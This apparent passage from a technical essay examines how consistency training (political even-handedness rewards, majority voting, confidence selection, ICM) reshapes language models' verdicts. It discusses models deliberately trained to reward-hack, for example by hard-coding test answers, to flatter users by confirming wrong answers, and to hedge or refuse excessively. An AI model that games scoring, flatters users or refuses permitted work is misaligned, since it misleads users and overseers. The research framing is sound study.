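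Two language-model judges score the answers. The sentiment judge compares the two answers in each pair for differences in tone, framing and standards of proof, which gives a score called Sentiment Consistency. The helpfulness judge rates each answer separately on how fully it does what the user asked. Helpfulness Consistency is the average of these ratings, so it doesn't directly measure whether both sides get equal help. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, and so would a model that half helped both. The score is a better measure of consistency near 100%, where both sides must be getting almost full help.

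Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 prompts for helpfulness and 500 for sentiment. The helpfulness prompts ask how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or figure is. A judge scores each answer from 0, for refusals and extreme hedging, to 5, for direct and thoughtful help.

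The sentiment prompts are open, as in "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge places the new answer on a scale between these anchors, from 1 on the left to 5 on the right, with 3 as the balanced middle. It also gives an auxiliary score for helpfulness, from 0 to 2. The reward r for an answer is:

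- r = r_help(h) for a helpfulness prompt
- r = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a) for a sentiment prompt

Here h is the helpfulness score, b the position between the anchors and a the auxiliary score. The functions turn these scores into rewards as follows:

| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_help | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| r_bias | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| r_aux | 0 | 1 | 3 | | | |

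Only the test compares answers in pairs. Training makes the model more even-handed by moving all its answers, whichever side they concern, towards the same targets. The target is full help on the helpfulness prompts and the midpoint between the anchors on the sentiment prompts. That midpoint has the same role as a clean prompt in copying. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the anchors are lopsided, the trained model's idea of balance will be too. When they tried having GPT-5.5 write the anchors, the left and right versions were indistinguishable or only faintly different for 55% of topics.

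### Why one reward is not enough

A model can satisfy a demand for balance by saying very little. If it answered every political request with caveats and refused to take a position, its answers about Islam and Christianity would match quite well. Phan and colleagues report that the sentiment training alone pushes a model towards this uniform caution. The helpfulness training alone pushes it to agree uncritically with every prompt, so it writes slanted praise or a slanted attack on request.

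The sentiment reward discourages hedging by multiplying the balance score by an auxiliary score. A balanced, substantive answer scores 4 × 3 = 12, while a balanced answer that hedges scores 4 × 1 = 4. Without the auxiliary score, both would score 4. Hedging still scores slightly higher than a substantive answer with a strong slant, which gets 1 × 3 = 3. On the separate helpfulness prompts, the worst hedging loses 4 points, which discourages it further.

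Phan and colleagues' results for other models show that the two scores can come apart without any such training:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before PCT | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
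| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Among the models tested without PCT or added instructions, Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the most balanced but by far the least helpful. Mistral Medium 3.5 was helpful but much less balanced. The instructions in the last row, which Anthropic uses on its own website, made Claude Opus 4.7 more balanced but less helpful, raising its sentiment score by 11.5 points and lowering its helpfulness score by 11.9.

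PCT raised both of Qwen3-14B's scores. Its help score of 95.1% means that the average help for the two sides can differ by no more than about ten points. Its sentiment score of 61.5% is the highest in the study but still leaves a good deal of slant. The sentiment score also depends on which model is the judge. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 for the scores in the table. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the trained model's sentiment score was only 45.2%, though still higher than any other model's under the same judge. On Anthropic's public test of political even-handedness, which uses quite different requests, Qwen3-14B went from 82% to 98%.

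### Lives and exchange rates

The training also changed how Qwen3-14B weighs human lives, although none of its rewards concerned this. Phan and colleagues measured the change with a test by Mazeika and colleagues, in which a model chooses between outcomes that affect different numbers of people from different groups. The choices yield an exchange rate, the number of people in one group whom the model treats as worth a fixed number in a comparison group. A rate of 1 means equal value. Before PCT, Qwen3-14B valued the lives of every non-white group in the test well below those of white people.

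Phan and colleagues report the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, their results are:

| Category | Comparison group | Before PCT | After PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | white people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | the model itself | 35 | 15 |

A factor of 38 means that the model's exchange rates were, on average, 38 times higher or lower than they would be if it valued the groups equally. The improvement is large for race and political orientation. But an exchange rate is a ratio, so the test can't show whether the model came to value the disadvantaged groups more or the comparison group less.

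Qwen3-14B's policy preferences also moved, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Democratic politicians have negative values and Republicans positive ones. PCT was meant to change how the model writes about politics, not which policies it prefers. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint between left and right on an issue isn't necessarily the position people would agree on. A developer who wanted the model to reflect such agreement would need a different target.

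A model can achieve equal treatment in very different ways. One that is gentler on Islam than on Christianity can become consistent by criticising Islam more harshly, criticising Christianity more gently, or declining to criticise either. PCT's helpfulness reward discourages declining, and its anchors set the tone that both answers should reach. In the trolley cases, a reward for equal treatment alone would be the same whether a model approves of all three acts (OOO), condemns all three (WWW) or evades all three questions. A further reward for definite answers would rule out evasion, but OOO and WWW would remain tied. To break the tie, the designer would have to add a term that favours one of them, such as a reward for saving the most lives.

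## When the most frequent or most confident answer wins

A developer who doesn't want to pick a reference answer can train on one selected from the model's own samples. Majority voting selects the most frequent answer, confidence-based selection takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and self-scoring has the model grade its own answers. None of these rules contains a moral principle, but each can favour one side of a contradiction, and for voting we can work out which side with simple arithmetic.

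### Repeated majority votes

Suppose the model calls an act permissible with probability p. In each round, the developer samples three answers and takes the majority verdict as a self-generated label. The developer does this many times and trains the model until its verdicts are distributed like the labels. A label is "permissible" when all three answers are, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The model's new probability of saying "permissible" is the sum:

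p′ = 3p² − 2p³

In the invented trolley example, the model calls pulling the lever permissible with probability 0.56. The first four rounds raise this to 0.590, 0.633, 0.695 and 0.777, and after seven rounds it is 0.994. The change in each round, p′ − p, equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 0.44 therefore goes to 0.410, 0.367, 0.305 and 0.223, and ends near 0. Taking more samples per vote speeds this up without changing the direction. With 101 samples, the first round takes 0.56 to about 0.89.

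The trapdoor and the push also start at 0.56, so all three cases end up "permissible" and the model settles on OOO. The model originally gave WWW a higher probability than OOO, 0.26 against 0.20, but a separate vote on each case ignores how the verdicts combine. If the model instead judged all three cases in one response, and the vote were taken over whole responses, WWW would be the most frequent answer and training would tend towards it.

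The three verdicts agree at the end only because they all started on the same side of 0.5. If the push had started at 0.44, the model would have ended up always calling the lever permissible and always calling the push wrong. For someone who thinks the acts are alike, the model would then contradict itself every time instead of occasionally. Voting case by case makes a model's answers to each case consistent across samples, but it doesn't reconcile its answers to different cases. GPT-4o, which gives firm and opposite verdicts on the lever and the push, would most likely keep both.

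### Which wordings go into the vote

The same thing can happen with two wordings of one case. Because the invented model leans towards "no", as described earlier, it gives the permissive verdict on the lever with probability 0.40 when asked "Is it permissible?" and 0.72 when asked "Is it wrong?". If the developer holds a separate vote for each question, the first probability falls to 0 and the second rises to 1, so the model always answers "no" to both questions.

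To avoid this, the developer can pool answers to both questions and train the model to give the majority verdict in either wording. If a share w of the samples comes from "Is it permissible?", the pooled probability of the permissive verdict is 0.72 − 0.32w. An equal mix gives 0.56, so the model learns to approve of pulling the lever. If three quarters of the samples come from "Is it permissible?", the probability is 0.48, and the model learns to condemn it. The verdict changes when w passes about 69%, so a developer who didn't count how many prompts used each wording would have decided the verdict without noticing.

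*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that gives an answer one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version. When the two majorities differ, as they do here, both verdicts earn the same reward of one point.

Another method looks for the answer that holds up best across wordings. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have a model paraphrase each question, answer both versions, and learn the answer a with the highest harmonic mean of its two frequencies:

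score(a) = 2 p₀(a) p₁(a) / (p₀(a) + p₁(a))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the answer's frequencies on the original and the paraphrase. The harmonic mean is low whenever either frequency is low. Suppose a model judges a Reddit quarrel in two wordings, with these invented frequencies:

| Verdict | First wording | Second wording | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
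| No one at fault | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Other party at fault | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Pooling the votes gives the verdict that the narrator is at fault, while the harmonic mean gives "no one at fault", which neither wording favours by itself. With only two possible verdicts, though, the harmonic mean always gives the same winner as pooling with equal weights, so using it would not change the verdicts in the trolley cases.

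The method ranked first in 28 of 30 comparisons on reasoning problems. It relies on the assumption that the correct answer keeps roughly the same probability in every faithful paraphrase, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. That is plausible for arithmetic, but in moral cases, a prejudice that the model shows in every paraphrase would pass this test as easily as a sound judgment.

### Majority votes in actual training

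Researchers have tested majority-vote training mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where they can compare the winning answer with the correct one. Theoretical results match the arithmetic above. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the likeliest answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. prove a similar result, assuming that the initial majority answer keeps winning the vote and that every update makes it more likely.

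The result also depends on the penalty that developers often add for moving away from a reference copy of the model. With a penalty of strength β, exactly optimising a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.56 becomes 0.776. If the developer replaces the reference copy with the newly trained model after each round, the probability then rises to 0.904 and 0.962, and approaches 1. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, shows that under exact optimisation the process stops after one step if the original model remains the reference. The invented model would then stay at 0.776 and still call pulling the lever wrong in 22% of its answers.

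In experiments, the model's initial favourite usually wins. He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence rather than agreement with the majority vote. In 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On a larger collection of problems, majority-vote training at first matched training with the correct answers, but later the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model trained on competition problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong. The most frequent answer's share of the samples approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

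When two answers are almost equally common, the less common one can win, because actual training uses a limited number of samples. If a developer takes a single majority vote of three samples on the lever question and trains hard on the result, there is a 41% chance that the label will be the model's less common answer, and later votes will reinforce it. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied competition between answers in three small models, using 500 multiple-choice questions chosen to cover a range of gaps between the two leading answers. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. Training continued on 1,792 decided questions, and none of them changed. The initial leader won 83% of the time when the model trained on one question alone, but 68% when it trained on 64 questions together.

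The drop from 83% to 68% comes from the parameters that the questions share. Hwang and colleagues show that even within a single question, the answers that are losing probability can pull down one of the two leading answers more than the other. This requires at least three possible answers, so it can't happen when the only options are "permissible" and "wrong", but it could when the model may also refuse or say that it depends. Other questions still influence the result in both cases.

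That influence can be very large. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that with 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the other prompts account for the rest. They trained a model with majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside its training set. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The recursion can't produce such corrections because it treats each case as if the model were learning nothing else.

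Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found much less repair. Across three models and two sets of problems, only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Correct minority answers survived for a while early in training but then disappeared, and once a wrong answer took over, the model rarely recovered. The two findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, whereas Wilson and colleagues used fresh, varied prompts for a short run and expect errors to build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same prompts.

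Wilson and colleagues also explain that wrong labels mostly cancel out in a large batch when the errors are specific to individual prompts, but not when they follow a common rule. Prompt-specific errors push the shared parameters in unrelated directions, so they average away. When the researchers flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule based on answer length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (identical directions have a cosine of 1).

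A lean towards "no" or towards inaction is an error of the second kind, because it pushes many moral verdicts the same way. Varying the prompts wouldn't remove it if they all asked for approval in the same form. The other cases in the batch could also decide a close verdict. A model that narrowly approves of pulling the lever, at 0.56, might well end up condemning it if most of the other training cases taught it to condemn. This is an inference from mathematics, where correct answers push the model in a common direction, which moral cases may not do.

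### Selecting by confidence or score

Keeping the most confident answer can resolve a contradiction much faster than taking a majority vote. Suppose the model gives only a verdict, and the developer keeps the most probable of three samples. Since "permissible" has probability 0.56 and "wrong" 0.44, the developer keeps "permissible" whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915. A majority vote over three samples would raise the probability of "permissible" only from 0.56 to 0.590.

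Most models explain their verdicts, however, so the score depends on the whole text. A condemnation in stock phrases may have a higher probability per word than a careful defence of the same act. In the extreme case where every condemnation outscores every approval, the developer keeps "permissible" only when it is the verdict in all three samples, and its probability falls from 0.56 to 0.56³, or 0.176. The way the score treats length also matters. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer made a model's answers too short, while two rewards that averaged over the words led to repetition.

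A theorem by Africa and Mani covers both directions. Their subject is misbehaviour, but the mathematics holds for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it condemns the act. Let S be an answer's score and let M be 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. They define

η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s)

which is the share of answers with the property among those that score s. The developer draws k independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer has the property at least as often as a random one, and its chance of having it never falls as k grows. If η never rises, the opposite holds.

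The proof uses the fact that the best of k scores is below some value t only if all k are, so its probability of being below t is that of a single score raised to the power k. Selection therefore favours high scores, and the property becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it and less common if they are less likely to. When η is flat, selection makes no difference on average. The theorem doesn't cover majority voting, because whether an answer wins a vote depends on the other samples and not on a score of its own.

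### Seven methods on models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani tested the effects of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave. The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, which lists it as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used further training to induce one of four behaviours:

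- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that develops after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
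- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

Each model then produced labels for new prompts, and the researchers trained it on them. Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT, which copy the response to a clean prompt. The other five worked as follows:

- Self-confidence keeps the one of three answers with the highest average log-probability per token.
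- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different sampling procedures and has a separate ranking model choose one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a data format, and keeps the plain one if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade a single answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the answer with the grade attached.

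The next table shows the share of runs in which each behaviour became less common, followed by the average change in percentage points. The last column shows the results of a control experiment with no selection.

| Behaviour | Runs | Runs in which it fell | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
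| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

(Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs. The rows add up to 682, apparently because the total includes 80 runs of ACT and BCT and the rows include 160.)

After consistency training, emergent misalignment and reward hacking mostly fell, but sycophancy mostly rose, even though the models already confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average beforehand. The rise is the more informative result, because sycophancy would also have fallen if further training had simply removed whatever behavior the researchers had induced. Results varied widely, however. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

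The results also depended on the models' earlier training and size. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the five labelling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points, while on the instruction-tuned version, which its developer had already trained as an assistant, they lowered it by 0.2 points. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts in both versions, 16.0 and 14.9 points. On models with 70 billion parameters, the labelling methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani call this result exploratory because they used a single random seed.

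### Whether selection causes the changes

When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the rate of misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 points from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest, so selection should have had little effect. This counts against the obvious explanation suggested by the theorem, that sycophantic answers score higher and reward hacks lower.

They also varied the number of candidates in the reward-hacking experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. With one candidate, and therefore no selection, reward hacking fell by 17%, 15% and 22% under self-confidence, diverse decoding and self-rewarding. With sixteen candidates, it fell by 10%, 10% and 7%. These appear to be relative changes from a starting rate of 22.8%, so even the largest would be about five percentage points. Selection wasn't necessary for a reduction in this experiment, but the differences are too small to establish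 that fewer candidates work better.

In the control, each model generated one answer per prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and was then trained on that answer. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as the better labelling methods did, and barely changed average sycophancy. Africa and Mani conclude that the reductions come mainly from training on the model's own answers, which as a group differ from its usual output, and that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

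The second conclusion is less secure. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, even though its average hardly moved, and in paired comparisons only multi-view consistency raised it significantly more than the control did. The largest increases came from self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0), which don't choose among several candidates. Diverse decoding does choose among candidates, but it lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points. Something in the scoring or rewriting may encourage flattery, but the theorem about picking the highest score doesn't explain these increases.

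For one-word moral verdicts, the control wouldn't be neutral. Greedy decoding would label the lever "permissible" every time, because 0.56 is more than 0.44, and a single round of training would push the model towards certainty. Even one random sample can have a milder effect if the developer lowers the temperature, which makes likely answers likelier. At a temperature of 0.7, which Africa and Mani used for self-confidence, the invented model's probability of answering "permissible" would rise from 0.56 to 0.585, almost as large a shift as a vote of three produces.

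### Stability as a predictor of what survives

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training preserves behaviour that stays the same under the variations used in training and weakens behaviour that doesn't. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Reward hacks took many forms, from repeating a question to inflate a count to guessing the test cases. To measure how much each behaviour varied, they compared the labels that two instruction-tuned Llama models of different sizes produced for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

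This would explain a result that the voting arithmetic can't. Before consistency training, the models hacked their rewards about 76% of the time, nearly as often as they flattered users, so both behaviours should have risen if the more common kind always won. But a rule that favours frequent or probable answers selects individual answers, and each hack may be rare even though hacks together make up 76% of the output. Sycophancy doesn't have this problem if nearly all of it takes the same form.

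The evidence for this explanation is still limited. A difference between two models only roughly indicates how much one model varies when the prompt or sampling method changes. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking increased at 70 billion parameters because larger models hack more coherently, but this is a hypothesis. The restaurant shortcut also fits the explanation poorly, since a fixed association between one word and a high rating looks stable, yet consistency training left it almost unchanged on average. The researchers induced all four behaviours artificially, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

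None of the four is a moral verdict, and majority voting wasn't among the seven methods, so any application to moral judgment is an inference, though a testable one. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, verdicts that everyone was at fault were far less stable under rewriting than those that blamed the other party. If consistency training favors the more stable verdicts, training on such rewrites should make "everyone at fault" rarer and leave most verdicts against the other party unchanged.

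The prediction depends on the choice of variations. If every training prompt uses the wording "Is it permissible?", a tendency to answer "no" is stable across them, so consistency training would preserve it along with the model's firmest moral judgments.

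## When verdicts are chosen for how well they predict one another

Voting and confidence scores settle one prompt at a time, so a model's verdict on the push does not directly affect the label for the lever. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that labels a whole collection of cases together. ICM searches for the set of labels that a base model can best predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. Wen and colleagues developed ICM for tasks such as checking maths solutions, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies it to moral judgments.

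### The score

ICM works on claims that the model labels true or false. For each claim, the algorithm puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability of the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled collection, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is zero, which occurs when the model can infer every label with certainty from the rest.

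A collection can score well for a bad reason. If every claim in the prompt has the label "true", the model will expect "true" again, whatever the next claim is about. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of contradictions, I(D), to get the full score:

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

The developer supplies the rule for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule from a task about which of two replies is more helpful, the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label.

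In the trolley cases, the rule would be that all three acts are alike, which requires a uniform answer rather than preventing one. A developer could pair each claim that an act is permissible with a claim that it is wrong, so that labeling every claim "true" would be contradictory. But the model could still satisfy the rule by condemning all three acts, labeling the first claim in each pair "false" and the second "true".

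Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and the other makes the same comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them, which rate either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code as more harmless, score badly because the model associates honesty with writing correct code. The other two are exact opposites, with one rating honesty and correct code as more harmless and the other rating lying and cheating that way. Each follows a single idea, so the rule can't separate them. The labelling with honesty and correct code wins because the model already finds it more likely that honesty is harmless.

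### The search

The number of possible labellings doubles with each new claim, so no computer can try them all on a realistic collection. ICM instead builds up a good one step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that the consistency rule connects to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given all the other labelled claims.
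4. Repair any contradictions this creates.
5. Keep the new set if its score U is higher than before. If the score has changed by Δ and Δ is not positive, keep the new set anyway with probability e^(Δ/T).

Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck early. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A set that scores 10 points lower has a 37% chance of being accepted at the start but only about 0.04% after a thousand steps. At the end, the developer fine-tunes the base model on the labels. Wen and colleagues used three passes through the data in their experiments.

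### Where a contradictory pair is settled

The contradiction count has little influence on the score. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, so each contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and at that value, with logarithms to base 2, the score falls just as much when a single label's probability drops from 1 to 0.97. This fits their observation that maximising U alone leaves many contradictions, which is why they added the repair in step 4.

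The repair takes one contradictory pair and lists every consistent way of labelling it. For each option, it computes U for the whole collection, leaving all other labels unchanged, and selects the option with the highest score. If that score is higher than the current one, the pair gets the new labels. Otherwise, the contradiction stays. The repair does not compare how strongly the model favours each of the two conflicting verdicts.

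We can follow this in the invented trolley model. Suppose the current labels call the lever permissible and the push wrong, so the developer's rule requires the two to agree. What happens depends on the label of the trapdoor:

| Trapdoor label | Score now | Both permissible | Both wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −∞ (OWW) | −57.9 (OWO) | 0 (WWW) | Both become wrong |
| Permissible | −57.9 (OOW) | −138.9 (OOO) | −∞ (WOW) | The contradiction stays |

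A score of −∞ means the pattern is impossible under the model; a real model would give it a very low score instead. In the first row, the repair drops the permissive verdict on the lever because two condemnations predict a third with certainty. In the second row, neither consistent option scores higher than the contradictory set, so the search may stop at the contradiction, depending on its starting labels. In both rows, the verdict on a case outside the pair determines the outcome.

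Wen and colleagues also describe a faster version for large collections, which resolves contradictions differently. It finds the most confident label in each group of claims that the rule connects and changes the other labels to fit. A single confident condemnation could therefore overturn two less confident approvals. In the trolley model, each act on its own is permissible with probability 0.56, so the whole group would become permissible.

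Later rounds would probably not correct this. The fast version divides the collection into parts and relabels each part after extra training on the others, but it never splits a connected group. In the first round, the model that relabels the push has therefore not trained on any labels for the lever or the trapdoor. Each round ends with training on the whole collection, so from the second round on, the model has already learned to call all three acts permissible. Unless unrelated cases shift its verdicts, the trolley group stays at OOO, whereas the original version scores WWW highest.

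The confidence rule may matter more in practice than the full search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the ingredients of ICM separately and found that two accounted for most of the improvement: using predictions from one round as examples in the next, and enforcing consistency by keeping the most confident answer. Together these closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the unaided model and the same model prompted with many correct examples. Reusing predictions as examples may itself make labels more predictable from one another, so mutual predictability could still contribute indirectly. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original ICM code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found the code slow, because its running time grows with the square of the number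 of claims.

### Coherence as the shortest description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work, built on a quantity closely related to mutual predictability. Their coherence score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of a whole set of verdicts, which turns the product described earlier into a sum:

χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The order of the cases does not matter if the model's probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability. Real language models obey them only approximately, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers.

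The most coherent set of verdicts is the one with the shortest description, because the coherence score with its sign reversed measures description length in an efficient code. Such a code gives likely messages shorter codewords than unlikely ones, and ideally uses −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p. In the trolley model, WWW takes 1.94 bits, OOO takes 2.32 and each mixed pattern takes 2.47.

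Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence favours underlying patterns over unrelated, memorised answers. But coherence is not just a preference for simple principles, because the length in bits depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. "All three acts are permissible" is as simple a rule as "all three acts are wrong", and it takes more bits only because this model assigns it a lower probability.

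The most coherent combination can also consist of answers that are individually unpopular. In Qiu and colleagues' example, a model answers which sauce goes with burgers and which with fries. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30 for each food, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries have 0.35 each. Mayonnaise on both still has a joint probability of 0.30, because those who choose it for one food always choose it for the other, while the combination of mustard and ketchup has a joint probability of 0.175.

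Mutual predictability uses all the other verdicts to predict each one, whereas coherence uses only those that come earlier in the list. The coherence terms therefore combine to give the probability of the whole set. Under mutual predictability, each verdict helps support the ones that support it. Qiu and colleagues connect this to a dispute about reflective equilibrium, in which some philosophers object that two-way support between beliefs is circular.

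### The three trolley cases

For the trolley model, the two scores are as follows:

| Pattern | Probability | Coherence score | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 0.26 | −1.94 | 0 |
| OOO | 0.20 | −2.32 | −2.78 |
| OOW, OWO or WOO (each) | 0.18 | −2.47 | −1.08 |

WWW scores 0 on mutual predictability because two condemnations always come with a third. In OOO, each approval has a probability of only about 0.53 given the other two. In OOW, the condemnation of the push has a probability of 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47, but each approval is certain given the other two verdicts. Mutual predictability therefore ranks OOW above OOO even though OOW is contradictory, while coherence ranks OOO above OOW.

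WWW still ranks first on both scores, so joint selection discards the approvals. Majority voting on each case starts from the same dispositions and the same principle but leads to OOO, which discards the condemnations instead.

The mixed patterns explain the difference. In a pooled vote, each contributes two votes for "permissible" and one for "wrong", so "permissible" gets a share of 0.20 + ⅔ × 0.54 = 0.56. Joint selection compares only OOO with WWW. It ignores the mixed patterns because approving of two acts and condemning the third violates the principle.

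This split can't occur with only two cases that must agree. Let a be the probability that the model calls both acts permissible, b the probability that it calls both wrong, and c the total probability of the two mixed patterns. Each mixed pattern gives one vote to either side, so the share of votes for "permissible" is a + c/2. Since a + b + c = 1, this equals

½ + (a − b)/2

which is more than one half exactly when a is greater than b. That is also when joint probability favours "permissible". Similar algebra shows that mutual predictability picks the same side too, provided all four patterns have some probability. With three cases, a mixed pattern has to favour one side, and the argument no longer works. It also fails if the model has a third possible answer, such as "it depends", because two cases are then enough for a split.

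Mutual predictability can depart much further from the model's individual verdicts than coherence does. Suppose we lower the probability of WWW to 0.05, raise OOO to 0.41 and leave the mixed patterns alone, so that the model calls each act permissible 77% of the time. Coherence selects OOO. But ICM's score would favour WWW, which still has a mutual predictability of 0, the highest possible, because the model never condemns exactly two acts.

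Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to roughly agree when a collection has many cases that depend only weakly on one another, because adding a few verdicts to the prompt then changes little. Moral cases matched by a principle may well depend strongly on each other, so this expectation is least reliable when a developer is trying to resolve a contradiction.

One small experiment suggests that the less common kind of answer can win in a real model. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. They then regenerated the answers one at a time for 2,048 rounds, each time showing the model its current answers to the other questions. The science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. An explanation of photosynthesis, for instance, became "a sacred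 invitation". The result is only suggestive for verdicts, because it concerns style and comes from the set-up that showed the effect most clearly of the three they tried.

### What the accuracy theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues also prove that coherence can protect accuracy. They assume that each case has a true answer and that the developer knows it for N randomly chosen cases. The developer selects the set of answers that maximises accuracy on those cases minus a penalty for long descriptions. If the complete set of true answers takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the accuracy of the selected set over all cases is at least

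1 − √[ (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ], where G = 2L + log₂ e

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 70% if the true answers take 20 bits to encode, but only 10% if they take 200. It falls to zero beyond about 247 bits. The guarantee is useful only if the model already predicts the true answers, taken together, fairly well.

Their main theorem concerns which probabilities to use for measuring length. Let P be the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to whole sets of answers before this procedure, and let D be the process that generates the true answers. For very small δ, the lower bound on accuracy is highest when P has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from D:

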